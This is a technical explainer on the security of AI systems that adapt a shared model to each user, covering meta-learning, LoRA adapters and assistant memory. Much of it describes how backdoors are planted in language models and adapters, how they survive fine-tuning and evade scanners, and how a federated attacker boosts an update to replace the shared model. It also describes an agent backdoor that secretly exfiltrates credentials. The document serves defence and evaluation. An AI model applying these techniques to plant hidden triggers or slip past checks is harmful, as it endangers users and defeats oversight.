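# Security of AI systems that adapt a shared model to each user

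## How a shared model adapts to each user, and where it can be attacked

Personalised AI systems start from one general model and adjust it to each user. A face recogniser may learn to recognise a new employee from five photographs, and a chat assistant may keep a record of what its user told it last month. Training a separate model from scratch for every person would take far more data than any one person has, so developers put most of the learning into a shared part and keep only a small part specific to each user, which also saves computing power. How many users an attack harms depends largely on which part it damages. Damage to the user-specific part usually harms one user, while damage to the shared part can reach everyone who starts from it.

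### Adaptation and meta-training

A model's parameters are the numbers that training sets. Meta-learning means training a model on many tasks or users so that it can adapt to a new one from little data. What comes out is a shared starting model: the common parameters from which every user's version departs. Adaptation is the fast step that turns it into one user's version, and it runs on adaptation examples, the few labelled examples or records that this version learns from. Meta-training is the slow process that improves the shared starting model across many users or tasks. (Papers write "initialization" or "meta-model" for the shared starting model, "inner loop" for adaptation, "outer loop" for meta-training and "support set" for the adaptation examples.)

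Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, gave the idea its best-known form, MAML. Write θ for the parameters of the shared starting model and Lᵢ for the loss of user i, a number that measures how wrong the model is on that user's examples. Adaptation moves θ a little way downhill on this loss:

θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here ∇Lᵢ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the step size. Several such steps can follow one another. Meta-training then tries the adapted version θᵢ′ on fresh examples from the same user and corrects the starting point so that this later test goes better, with a step size β of its own:

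θ ← θ − β ∇ Σᵢ Lᵢ(θᵢ′)

Training tests the adapted parameters and uses the result to correct the starting ones. Finn and colleagues describe the resulting model as easy to fine-tune, with small parameter changes producing large improvements on a new task. This sensitivity is useful but also a security concern, because a model that responds strongly to five honest examples will probably do the same with five tampered ones.

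MAML's correction requires a gradient through a gradient, which is expensive. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018), in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms*, proposed a cheaper scheme called Reptile. It adapts to one task for k ordinary training steps, then moves the starting point part of the way towards wherever those steps ended:

θ ← θ + ε(θ′ − θ)

With n tasks or users in a round, the starting point moves by the average of their displacements:

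θ ← θ + (ε/n) Σᵢ (θᵢ′ − θ)

If k is 1, this is the same as ordinary training on everybody's data at once. With more steps, the update also pushes the gradients from different batches of the same task into agreement, so that learning from one batch helps on the next. The paper shows the effect in a toy example where the tasks are sine waves of random height and phase. Because the waves average out to zero, the best that joint training can do is a function that is zero everywhere. Reptile's starting model also outputs roughly zero everywhere, but after 32 gradient steps on ten points of a new wave, it fits the whole wave closely. Two starting models can thus look alike before adaptation and differ greatly after it, which makes it hard to vet a starting model by testing it before it adapts.

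Nichol and colleagues point out that the averaged form of Reptile is nearly the same as an older method in which separate machines train locally and periodically pool their parameters. Federated learning has the same structure, with users' devices sending model updates, but no raw data, to a server that combines them. The averaging formula includes no check on how a participant arrived at θᵢ′, so attackers can send updates that no honest training would produce.

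### A one-parameter example

Suppose the model has a single parameter θ, and the value that would suit a certain user is c. Let the loss be (θ − c)²/2. Its gradient is θ − c, so one step of size α leaves a fraction 1 − α of the gap between them. After m steps the user's version stands at

c + (1 − α)^m (θ − c)

With α = 0.2 and m = 5, the factor (1 − α)^m is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so about a third of the starting error remains when adaptation stops. If someone displaces the shared parameter by 3 units, every user's version ends up about 1 unit off. Twenty steps would leave roughly 1% of the starting error, so longer adaptation nearly eliminates this sort of error.

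Adaptation does nothing against another sort of tampering. If the model has a second parameter that matters only for inputs the user's examples never contain, the loss on those examples does not depend on it. Its gradient is zero, so no number of adaptation steps will change a value that someone planted there. A backdoor can survive adaptation for the same reason. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase or a small mark in the corner of an image. Users' own examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the parts of the model that respond to it. Meta-training does not help either if no honest participant's examples exercise the second parameter, because θᵢ′ − θ is then zero in that direction for all of them, and so is the average.

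The toy example exaggerates, because in a real network most parameters serve many purposes and receive some gradient from almost any data. Many training set-ups also include weight decay, a penalty that slowly shrinks even idle parameters. How much of a planted behaviour survives therefore has to be measured. Researchers report both clean accuracy, which is accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The example shows why they report both, since an attacker who alters only the second parameter leaves clean accuracy unchanged and may still succeed on every input that carries the trigger.

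The attacker can also change c, the mean of the user's five adaptation examples. Shifting one example by d shifts c by d/5, and since five steps cover about two thirds of the distance to c, the user's version moves by about 0.13d. With fifty examples, the same shift would have a tenth of the effect. This is called poisoning, which means any change to training data, adaptation data or model updates that makes the resulting model misbehave. Few-example learning is an attractive target for poisoning because each example has so much weight.

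These effects stay with one user until the server combines the users' versions into the shared starting point. Suppose a Reptile round combines ten users with ε = 1, and one of them trains towards a false target a distance D from the true one. That user's version ends up 0.67D from where it should be, which moves the shared starting point by 0.067D. After another user adapts for five steps, a third of that shift remains, about 0.02D. If the same ten users take part in every round and the dishonest one persists, the starting point settles 0.1D from where it should be. These displacements are modest when the attacker trains as instructed, but an attacker who sends the server an arbitrary θᵢ′ can make them as large as the server will accept.

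### Other ways to adapt

MAML and Reptile adapt by changing all the weights. Other systems leave the network alone and compare each new input with stored examples. *Prototype networks*, which *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) introduced, first pass each example x through a network g that turns it into a vector. The prototype of a class is the mean of the vectors of its examples. As *Learning from Few Examples* (2022) writes it out for a class c with example set S_c,

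v_c = (1/|S_c|) Σ g(x), summed over the examples x in S_c

and the probability that a new input belongs to class c is proportional to exp(−d), where d is the squared distance between the input's vector and v_c. The d/5 rule from the example above carries over directly: one altered example out of five moves the prototype by a fifth of the distance that its own vector moved.

*Matching networks* skip the averaging. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (2016), the output is a weighted combination of the labels of the stored examples, ŷ = Σᵢ a(x, xᵢ) yᵢ, where the weight a increases with the similarity between the new input x and the stored example xᵢ. A mislabelled example can therefore dominate the output for inputs that resemble it but barely affect others, so it is harder to detect from overall accuracy. In both designs, an operator can remove a bad example's influence on the classifier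 by deleting the example, whereas a gradient step leaves traces in the weights.

A network can also read the adaptation examples as part of its input. *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on few-example image classifiers, including a design of this kind called SNAIL, alongside MAML and prototype networks. SNAIL takes in a sequence of labelled examples followed by one unlabelled input and outputs the missing label, so the paper describes the examples as acting as the parameters of the adapted model. The experiments assume a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and its adaptation procedure. This assumption is realistic for a starting model that anybody can download, but harder to meet when a service keeps its weights private.

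Large language models, the text-generating models behind chat assistants, are too big for a full copy per user to be practical. The usual economy is an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a large model for one user or task. The commonest type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, give its formula: where a layer of the original model computes W₀x, the adapted layer computes

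h = W₀x + BAx

with W₀ frozen and only the thin matrices A and B open to training. For a square layer 4,096 wide and adapter matrices of rank 8, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers against 16.8 million in the layer itself, or 0.4%. One adapter per user is the scheme of *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024), known as OPPU.

Giving each user their own adapter often separates users cleanly, but not always. *PLUME* (2026) describes how OPPU, before any personal training, trains a global adapter on all users' data together. The weights that serve user u are then W₀ + BA + BᵤAᵤ, and only the last term is private. The method in *Personalized Pieces* (2024) shares more. It trains adapters for some representative users, splits them by layer and assembles other users' adapters from the pieces, so one user's data can shape another user's model although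 the base weights never change. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) lists a federated variant with two adapters per participant, only one of which goes to the server. "One adapter per user" can mean any of these designs, so a security review has to find out which one is in use.

A hypernetwork, a network that outputs another model's weights, removes the need for per-user training. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypernetwork that runs on a person's phone and turns examples of their writing into a complete adapter. The system of Tan and colleagues does much the same from a user profile. In the phone design, each adapter matrix is roughly a mixture of building-block matrices that were fixed during the developers' training, and the user's text only sets the proportions.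 Tampering with that text can therefore change the mixture but cannot add a building block. An attacker could add one to every user's adapter by tampering with the hypernetwork.

Lastly, a system may leave every weight untouched and put what it holds about the user into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question. Luo, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Meets Safety*, write this as

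y = LLM(x, U, M)

where x is the current question, U a compact profile of the user and M a memory built from past interactions. This is close to SNAIL's arrangement, with a memory record in the place of a labelled image. The security consequence is that text now does the work of parameters, and far more people can write text that reaches a user's memory than can touch a model's weights.

### What is in use in 2026

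The large consumer assistants have shipped memory of this last kind. ChatGPT's began in April 2024 as a list of facts that users mostly had to ask it to save. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process that builds memory from many past chats followed in April 2025, and in mid-2026 the company began rolling out a more capable version, first to paying users in the United States and then to free accounts. OpenAI speaks of serving hundreds of millions of users. It describes the memory as context for their later conversations and does not mention separate weights for each person. The sources go well beyond what the user typed, and OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region.

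Anthropic's assistant Claude has memory on by default for individual plans, according to Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. On team and enterprise plans, the account's owner decides whether memory is available. Google's counterpart, Personal Intelligence, draws on Gmail and Photos for users who choose to connect them. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* calls the technical task "context packing", which amounts to getting the relevant parts of a very large store of personal data to the model at the right moment.

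Data from a user's account can still reach the shared model. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models when the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, it does not train on content from business, enterprise or education workspaces. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* states that Gemini does not train directly on a user's inbox or photo library but does train on limited material such as specific prompts and responses. These systems therefore also have a slow outer loop, in which user data changes the shared model through training, even where the fast step only changes the prompt. One conversation among so many has negligible weight on ordinary topics, but it would have more weight on a rare trigger phrase because few other conversations contain that phrase.

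Running a language model locally is an established product feature on phones, but training one for each user is not. Augenstein and colleagues attribute this to limited memory. High-end phones have 12 to 16 GB of working memory for everything they run, the weights of one representative on-device model take up 3.2 GB even when compressed to four bits each, and fine-tuning needs far more memory than answering a query. Android's platform for local models accepts LoRA adapters, so it could load a personal one, but personal adapters are still at the research stage. Augenstein and colleagues tested their hypernetwork on public datasets, as did Tan and colleagues. Generated adapters are commercially attractive because they can make responses faster. In tests by Tan and colleagues, a query took about 40 milliseconds with a generated adapter and about 460 with the user's full history in the prompt.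 Many of the researchers work at Google or Amazon, and defenders should expect designs like these to reach products.

At least one provider, by contrast, is phasing out customer fine-tuning, a service that lets customers train a provider's model on data they upload. Some customers use it to remove a model's safety training. OpenAI closed its self-serve version to organisations that were new to it on May 7, 2026, and on July 2 to those that had not queried a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new jobs until January 6, 2027. Their existing tuned models will remain available until OpenAI retires the base models, so the risk from past training will outlast the service. Tessl, a software vendor, wrote on its blog that customers can still fine-tune Google's and Anthropic's models through the managed cloud platforms Vertex AI and Amazon Bedrock, but a vendor's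 blog is weak evidence, and anyone relying on this claim should check with the platforms. Providers cannot stop users from fine-tuning models with downloadable weights, because users can train adapters on their own machines.

### Parties and access points

Five parties affect the security of these systems. The provider trains the shared starting model and usually runs the service, though an application company may build on someone else's base model, in which case users must trust both providers. The user supplies adaptation data and may be the victim or the attacker. Other users share the starting model and perhaps a global adapter. Outside authors, who don't need an account, write the emails, web pages and documents that end up in the memory stored for a user or in training data. Adapter suppliers publish or sell add-on weights that others attach to a model.

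| Access point | Who can reach it | Whom it harms | Does the harm stay in one account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model before adaptation | Provider's staff, the supplier of a downloaded base model, outside authors whose text enters its training data | Every user | No. Each version inherits whatever adaptation fails to remove |
| Updates or chats that feed meta-training or later training | Any user who contributes | Other users | No. It spreads through the shared starting model |
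| Global adapter, or adapter pieces taken from some users | Users whose data or pieces the provider reuses | Users who receive them | No. It spreads although the base weights stay the same |
| Hypernetwork | Provider's staff, its supplier | Every user who gets a generated adapter | No |
| Adaptation examples | The user, an intruder in the account, outside authors whose material the user adopts | That user | Yes, unless the adapted version returns to the server |
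| Profile and memory in the prompt | The user, an intruder, outside authors through mail, files and web pages | That user, and people the assistant deals with on the user's behalf | Mostly. Chats used for training open a way out |
| Adapter from a third party | Its supplier | Everyone who attaches it | No, but it stops at the accounts that load it |
| Fine-tuning access | The customer | People who use the tuned model, and third parties it helps to harm | It stays in the customer's version; the base model does not change |
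| Answers and uploaded updates, as a source of private data | The provider, and other users who send queries | The user whose data shaped them | One user's data leaks; if it has entered shared weights, any user may be able to draw it out |

An attack can cross from one row to another. Under the settings that OpenAI documents, an email from a stranger can contribute to a user's memory, the memory can shape a chat, and the chat can become training material if the user has left model improvement on. It is much less certain that hostile content would survive all three steps, because it may be summarised, filtered out or diluted, and attackers have more direct ways to reach the shared model. But hostile content that gets only as far as the user's memory can still harm that user.

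## Checking the shared starting model before users adapt it

The developer of a personalised service usually starts from a base model trained by someone else, and may add an adapter from a public repository. Before any user data comes in, the developer has to decide whether the resulting model is fit to be the starting point for every user. Ordinary quality tests cannot establish this, because a competent attacker preserves the model's accuracy on normal inputs.

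### How a backdoor gets in before release

An attacker who can add text to the training data can write examples that pair a trigger with the answer they want, and the model learns this pairing along with its intended task. An attacker who has the finished weights can edit them directly. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, used one such editing method, BadEdit, with only 15 prompts. An attacker can also plant the backdoor in an adapter that the developer downloads and attaches.

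Poisoning an adapter takes very little data. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to distinguish harmless prompts from "prompt injections", meaning text written to hijack an assistant. The base model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the clean training set had 546 examples. Lelle added 25 examples in which an injection followed a citation of a particular internet standard and was labeled "harmless". The trained adapter then labeled every test injection that followed this citation as harmless. Its accuracy on clean data was 95.7%, the same as that of an adapter trained without the poisoned examples. For the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, 15 poisoned examples were enough for an average attack success rate of 96%.

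Large base models come from a few well-known companies, but adapters mostly come from individuals. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that no organization certifies these adapters and that users can do little to verify who made them. An attacker can also take a popular adapter, add a backdoor without access to the original training data, and publish the result as equivalent to the original.

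### What signatures and provenance records can establish

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A developer can compare hashes to confirm that a downloaded base model is the file its publisher released. A digital signature also ties the file to the publisher, because only the holder of a secret key can produce it. Both checks take little computation and detect a copy that somebody altered in transit. Neither detects problems introduced before the publisher signed the file, so a model trained on poisoned data can still have a valid hash and signature.

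A provenance record lists the base model, training data and training steps used to produce a file. It lets a developer reject material of unknown origin and, if a backdoor is found later, identify every account that depends on the affected file. But the supplier writes the record, and Lelle assumes, realistically, that people who download an adapter cannot independently verify its training data, training procedure or author. An honest supplier may also have missed 25 bad rows in a dataset collected from elsewhere. Retraining the adapter from the listed data would replace the supplier's file, but the new adapter would still be trained on the bad rows.

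### Why benign fine-tuning may not remove it

One might hope that adaptation on honest data would wash a backdoor out. Let L_c be the loss on the honest task and L_b the loss on the backdoor, which is low when the trigger works. A small honest training step moves the weights by −α∇L_c and therefore changes the backdoor's loss by about

−α ∇L_b · ∇L_c

If the two gradients are unrelated, this product is zero and honest training leaves the backdoor unchanged, like the idle second parameter in the earlier toy model. Honest training erases the backdoor if the gradients point in opposite directions and strengthens it if they point the same way.

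Cui and colleagues built an attack, P-Trojan, on the last case. It selects trigger words whose gradient lines up with that of the honest task, measured at the outputs of the model's last layer to save computation. They planted backdoors in three small language models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA3.2 with 1 billion. The honest task was judging whether a film review was positive or negative, and the trigger made the model refuse to answer. They then played the part of an innocent user. A clean-up round trained the model on untampered film reviews, and a second round trained it on programming and school mathematics. For comparison they ran BadEdit, a plain trigger of rare words (BadNet), and a trigger tuned only to work well at release (BadNet-CE). For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attack success rates were:

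| Attack | At release | After clean-up | After code and maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| BadNet-CE | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clean fine-tuning works against a crude backdoor, at least in this model, but fails against one designed to survive it. Reversing the order of the two rounds made almost no difference, and P-Trojan was still at 98% at the end.

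The 100% in the last column depends on the film reviews that Cui and colleagues mixed into the second round, as developers often do to stop a model from forgetting an old skill. Without them, P-Trojan's success fell to 67%, and accuracy on film reviews fell to 81%. This kind of backdoor is tied to a skill, and whatever preserves the skill tends to preserve the backdoor too. In a personalised service, users' own data may have this effect if they keep using the model for the task that the attacker chose. The models in this experiment are tiny by current standards, and it is unknown how the percentages would change for large ones.

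### Why low-rank adapters forget even less

Cui and colleagues mostly updated all the weights. Personal adapters leave the base model frozen, which is worse for the defender. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, write the adapted weights as

W′ = W_clean + W_pois + s·BA

where W_clean is the part of the base weights that serves the honest task, W_pois the part that serves the backdoor, BA the low-rank update and s a scaling factor that the developer sets. The split is conceptual, since nobody can read W_pois off a real model. Training changes only BA. It could cancel W_pois, but clean data contain no hint of where W_pois lies. The other possibility is that BA pushes so hard towards the right answer that it drowns out the trigger.

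How hard it must push depends on singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Write σ_pre for the largest singular value of the base weights and σ_Δ for that of BA. For a simple linear classifier, Luong and Chen prove that the right answer wins on a triggered input once s exceeds

s* = ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_pre / σ_Δ

Here ρ_bd is how strongly the backdoor pushes towards the attacker's answer, ρ_cl is how strongly the update pushes towards the right answer, and ρ_tr is a bound on how much the trigger can disturb the update's push. In an invented example where ρ_bd = 0.5, ρ_cl − ρ_tr = 0.25 and the base weights are ten times as strong as the update, s would have to exceed 20. With common settings, Lelle's adapters have s = 1. If ρ_tr is as large as ρ_cl, the formula gives no threshold.

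Luong and Chen attribute LoRA's poor forgetting to the size and direction of its updates, rather than to the usual explanation that a low-rank matrix can't express enough. In the models they measured, σ_Δ was far smaller than σ_pre in every layer, and the updates partly followed directions already present in the base weights, which may include the trigger's. Increasing s alone suppressed the backdoor in a LLaMA model, but only at large values, and the largest damaged ordinary accuracy.

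Their remedy, RoRA, has three parts. During training it randomly blanks out some of the base weights, so that the update has to learn more of the honest task itself. It adds a penalty when the update overlaps with the base weights' main directions. After training, it scales each layer's update until its largest singular value matches that of the base weights. The tests used two simple triggers, a rare word and a fixed sentence, on three classification tasks. A selection of the attack success rates after adaptation on clean data:

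| Model, trigger and task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare word, film reviews | 78% | 100% | 7% |
| LLaMA, rare word, product reviews | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| RoBERTa, sentence, film reviews | 9% | 87% | 17% |
| RoBERTa, sentence, grammar judgements | 98% | 100% | 75% |

Plain LoRA left attack success at 84% or higher in all 18 combinations of model, trigger and task. After full fine-tuning, attack success ranged from 9% to 100% and barely fell on grammar judgements, so the common advice to prefer full fine-tuning is only sometimes right. RoRA is clearly better than LoRA and adds at most 17% to training time, but 60% to 75% of attacks with the sentence trigger still succeeded on grammar judgements in BERT and RoBERTa. RoRA is also sensitive to its settings: when Luong and Chen blanked out 5% of LLaMA's base weights instead of 10%, attack success on film reviews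 was 54% instead of 2%. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot measure attack success, and so cannot use it to tune the setting. I would use RoRA to lower the risk from a base model that has passed other checks, but not to justify accepting a doubtful one.

A service that personalises only through the prompt changes no weights, so a backdoor in its base model stays fully intact.

### Probing behaviour

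Adaptation doesn't reliably remove a backdoor, so the developer has to look for one. Behavioural probing means running the model on inputs that might contain the trigger. Lelle's version needs the base model and the adapter, inputs with known right answers, a list of candidate trigger phrases, and a few adapters the developer knows are clean, for instance from having trained them. It does not need the training data.

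1. Choose inputs on which a wrong answer would serve an attacker. In Lelle's case these were 60 injections that the classifier ought to flag.
2. Put each candidate phrase in front of every input, and record the share of wrong answers for each phrase.
3. Calculate the mean share over all phrases, and the gap between the worst phrase and this mean. A large gap points to a narrow trigger. A high mean points to a backdoor that many phrases set off.
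4. Do the same for the clean adapters, and treat any adapter that scores above all of them as suspect.

Lelle tried this with 21 phrases on 30 poisoned adapters and 4 clean ones. It caught all 30 poisoned adapters, even without the exact trigger on the list, because other citations from the same series of internet standards (RFCs) also set off the backdoor. With every RFC citation removed from the list, it caught 25 by the gap and 26 by the mean. The ones it missed had only 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and in that range the attack worked only about a third to half of the time.

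There were no false alarms among those four adapters, but none were possible, because step 4 sets the threshold just above the highest clean score. Better evidence is that the same threshold for the gap correctly classified seven adapters for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen and four for Llama 3.2 1B, though only one in each group was clean.

The main weakness of this check is its phrase list. A Qwen adapter poisoned with one RFC citation responded to other RFC citations 96% of the time, but to similar citations of other standards bodies only 17% of the time. The Llama adapters, trained on the same bad examples, had learned to respond to the word "per" at the start of the citation. With another trigger, made of ordinary English words about an administrator's permission, the gap check failed entirely when the list contained nothing similar to the trigger. A list therefore has to cover many unrelated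 words and phrases, and a pass shows only that none of the listed phrases triggered the bad behavior.

Probing a chat assistant is harder than probing a classifier because an assistant can go wrong in more ways. In *SilentCall* (2026), a system date in 2026 triggers an agent's backdoor. The agent gives the user the same reply it would give without the trigger, but also makes a hidden call to a tool that sends out credentials. A tester who reads only the replies will miss it. Testers have to record every tool call, and vary the date and other surrounding conditions as well as the user's words.

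Other methods try to find the trigger instead of guessing it. One scanner from Microsoft gets a model to repeat poisoned training examples it has memorised, then searches them for recurring strings. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models whose trigger always produced the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It may miss triggers that depend on context. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to the trigger of a backdoored Llama-2-7B, but none of them activated the backdoor, so a human would still need to investigate its output. Scanners can also raise too many false alarms to be useful. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes one that labelled clean models "suspicious" in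 its first trial, which covered three backdoored models and five clean ones. False alarms are an even bigger problem when a service checks many models.

### Inspecting an adapter's weights

The second check examines the adapter's weights without running it, so the developer doesn't have to guess the trigger. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes one such check.

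1. Collect adapters of known status for the same family of base models. They used 400 benign and 100 poisoned ones per family.
2. In one late layer, multiply out the update BA for each of the four attention matrices, the parts of the network that decide which words bear on which.
3. Reduce each update to five numbers: its largest singular value, its overall size, the share of the largest singular value in the total, how evenly the singular values are spread, and how many extreme entries the matrix has.
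4. Fit a simple statistical classifier (logistic regression) to the resulting 20 numbers and set a threshold on adapters held back from the fitting.
5. Score the new adapter.

The check made no mistakes on 50 fresh benign and 50 fresh poisoned adapters for each of three families (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B), but no false alarms in 50 tries is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The bigger limitation is that the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the calibration set, a rare character string and the phrase "Important update:". Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assume the attacker doesn't know about the check, and acknowledge that one who does could try to spread the backdoor more thinly over the weights.

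Lelle's results are another reason for caution. A simpler weight statistic, the variation in update size across the adapter's matrices, separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the 4 clean ones on the small Qwen model. It was of little use on the 7-billion-parameter model, because the random starting values of training changed the weights more than the poisoning did. The best of 19 statistics caught only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters there without a false alarm. The two papers' findings also conflict on what a backdoor looks like. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues find the update's strength concentrated in few directions, but measures of concentration did hardly better than chance in Lelle's tests. Lelle also swapped a clean adapter's activity into a poisoned one and found that the backdoor ran mainly through the feed-forward blocks, which the 20-number check does not cover. Different attacks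 and different layers may explain the conflict, but nobody has shown that they do. For now, inspection is a quick first filter on a base model for which the developer has calibrated it, and a model that passes still needs probing.

### Testing what users will actually get

Both checks are often run on a file as it arrives, but users never run that file alone. They use the base model after adaptation, perhaps with a global adapter and a personal one. In Cui and colleagues' experiment, the trigger tuned only for release fell to 4% after the clean-up round, a rate that a small set of probes could easily miss, and rose to 17% after the training on code and mathematics. Combining adapters can also weaken a backdoor. In *When LoRA Betrays* (2026), one poisoned adapter for an image generator worked 99.8% of the time alone and 91.6% of the time in a stack of four. For a backdoor tied to a visual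 style, the rate dropped from 81.4% to 65.5%. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) shows that adapters that each pass a safety test alone can misbehave once merged.

Weight inspection comes first, while each adapter is still a separate file, because merging blends its weights into the base model's. Probing comes last, on the merged and adapted model. A service with a million users can't probe every adapted version, but it can adapt the starting model to a few dozen test accounts with realistic data, using the same procedure and adapters as in production, and probe those. It should repeat this whenever the base model, a shared adapter or the adaptation settings change. If the service feeds users' updates back into the shared weights, a passing result holds only until the next round of updates, because those updates can contain backdoors.

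## Accepting users' updates into the shared starting model

A service that keeps learning after release has to take in material it did not produce. Users may send model updates or rate answers, and the outputs of their adapted versions may later become training data. Each of these can improve the shared starting model but may also let a single user damage it for everyone.

### How one update can replace the shared model

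Federated meta-learning combines the pooling of federated learning with a meta-training method such as Reptile. A round goes as follows.

1. The server picks n users at random and sends them the shared starting model θ.
2. Each device builds small practice tasks from its own data, runs many Reptile steps on them and ends at a starting point of its own, θᵢ.
3. The device sends the server the difference, δᵢ = θᵢ − θ.
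4. The server adds the average difference to the shared model: θ ← θ + (1/n) Σᵢ δᵢ.

An attacker who has trained a backdoored version θ_a of the shared model θ multiplies the difference θ_a − θ by a boosting factor λ before sending it, because averaging n updates would otherwise leave only 1/n of it. The server then adds (λ/n)(θ_a − θ) to the shared model. With λ = n, the next shared model is θ_a plus the sum of the honest updates divided by n. Late in training the honest updates are small, so everyone receives something very close to the attacker's model. Some servers give more weight to users with more data, which lets an attacker who overstates their amount of data use less boosting.

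### The 2020 experiments

*Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* (Chen, Golubchik and Paolieri, 2020) tested whether a single boosted update could plant a lasting backdoor. The system had four users, one of them hostile, and the server collected three updates per round. Honest users first trained the shared model until it performed well, and then the attacker took part once, with λ = 3.

The experiments used two collections of small images. Omniglot has 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and mini-ImageNet has 100 classes of colour photographs. In each test, the model adapted to five examples of each of five classes and then sorted new images into those classes. On mini-ImageNet, the attacker took pictures of yawls (a kind of sailing boat), added a small visual mark as the trigger, and labelled them "arctic fox". The attacker also included correctly labelled images in the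 same training to keep accuracy high on images without the trigger. The backdoor could harm only users whose five classes included the arctic fox.

The attacker trained far more than an honest user does in a round. On Omniglot, the attacker ran 50,000 rehearsals of adaptation in about 21 hours, compared with an honest user's 1,000 per round. On mini-ImageNet, the attacker ran 150,000 in about 7.5 hours, compared with an honest user's 100 per round. Both runs used a machine with one data-centre graphics card.

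The table gives attack success rates, first on the images the attacker had trained with and then on new ones. Random guessing among five classes would score 20%.

| Correctly labelled images of the attacked class | Omniglot, after the attack | Omniglot, 50 honest rounds later | mini-ImageNet, after the attack | mini-ImageNet, 100 honest rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% / 77% | 50% / 50% | 74% / 55% | 68% / 48% |
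| In honest users' meta-training | 92% / 83% | 50% / 50% | 76% / 50% | 69% / 42% |
| In their adaptation examples too | 90% / 75% | 40% / 40% | 65% / 32% | 55% / 25% |

Clean accuracy on unfamiliar classes stayed above 98% on Omniglot, so an operator monitoring it would have seen almost no change. On mini-ImageNet, it fell from about 60% to 50%, which an operator should notice.

Correctly labeled pictures of yawls in honest users' meta-training data hardly weakened the attack, probably because none of them carried the mark. They helped more among the adaptation examples, but most of the effect on the attacker's own images remained. Longer adaptation also had little effect. When Chen and colleagues let honest users adapt for 500 steps instead of 50, the attack success rate on Omniglot stayed above 80% if the adaptation examples did not include the attacked class, and fell by only about 10%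 if they did. On mini-ImageNet, it did not change without the attacked class and fell by about 20% with it.

A later version of the work, *Defending Against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning* (Chen, Babakniya and colleagues, 2022), added photographs of celebrities' faces. It used a black cowboy hat as the trigger, to make the model mistake one man wearing the hat for somebody else. With either four or eight users, the attack succeeded on 98% of the attacker's images and 90% of new ones, while accuracy on clean images stayed around 85%.

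The 2020 experiments strongly favoured the attacker, who sent one of only three updates. A quarter of all accounts were hostile, boosting an update threefold was enough to cancel the averaging, and the server accepted updates of any size. For mobile phones, *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) suggests ten million users or more, with 100 to 1,000 taking part in each round. With 1,000 in a round, the attacker would have to boost the update a thousandfold, which any limit on size would stop, and one account among ten million would take part only once in 10,000 rounds on average. The 2020 ratio is more realistic for a handful of hospitals that train a model together. For a large service, the experiments show how long a backdoor in the shared model can last, but not how easily an attacker could insert one.

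### Removing the backdoor on the user's device

Chen and colleagues propose a defence that each user runs locally, so the server does not need to inspect users' updates. It replaces the network's last layer, which turns an image's features into a class, with a matching network. The class then depends on the user's own labelled examples, which the attacker does not control.

The features themselves may still be corrupted, so the user first blends the shared weights with random ones:

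θ′ = δθ + (1 − δ)θ_random, with δ = 0.3

(This δ is a mixing proportion, unrelated to the updates δᵢ.) The user first trains a few extra parameters that set how much each feature counts, keeping θ′ fixed, and then trains all the parameters together.

Within a few passes over the data, attack success fell to about 20%, the rate expected from guessing. If the user's examples included the attacked class, attack success fell to about 0% on Omniglot and 10% on mini-ImageNet. Clean accuracy stayed above 96% on Omniglot, but on mini-ImageNet it was about 35%, compared with 50% for the attacked model and 60% for the model before the attack. Few operators would accept such a loss to remove a backdoor they aren't sure exists. On the celebrity faces, about 40% of attacks still worked after the defence.

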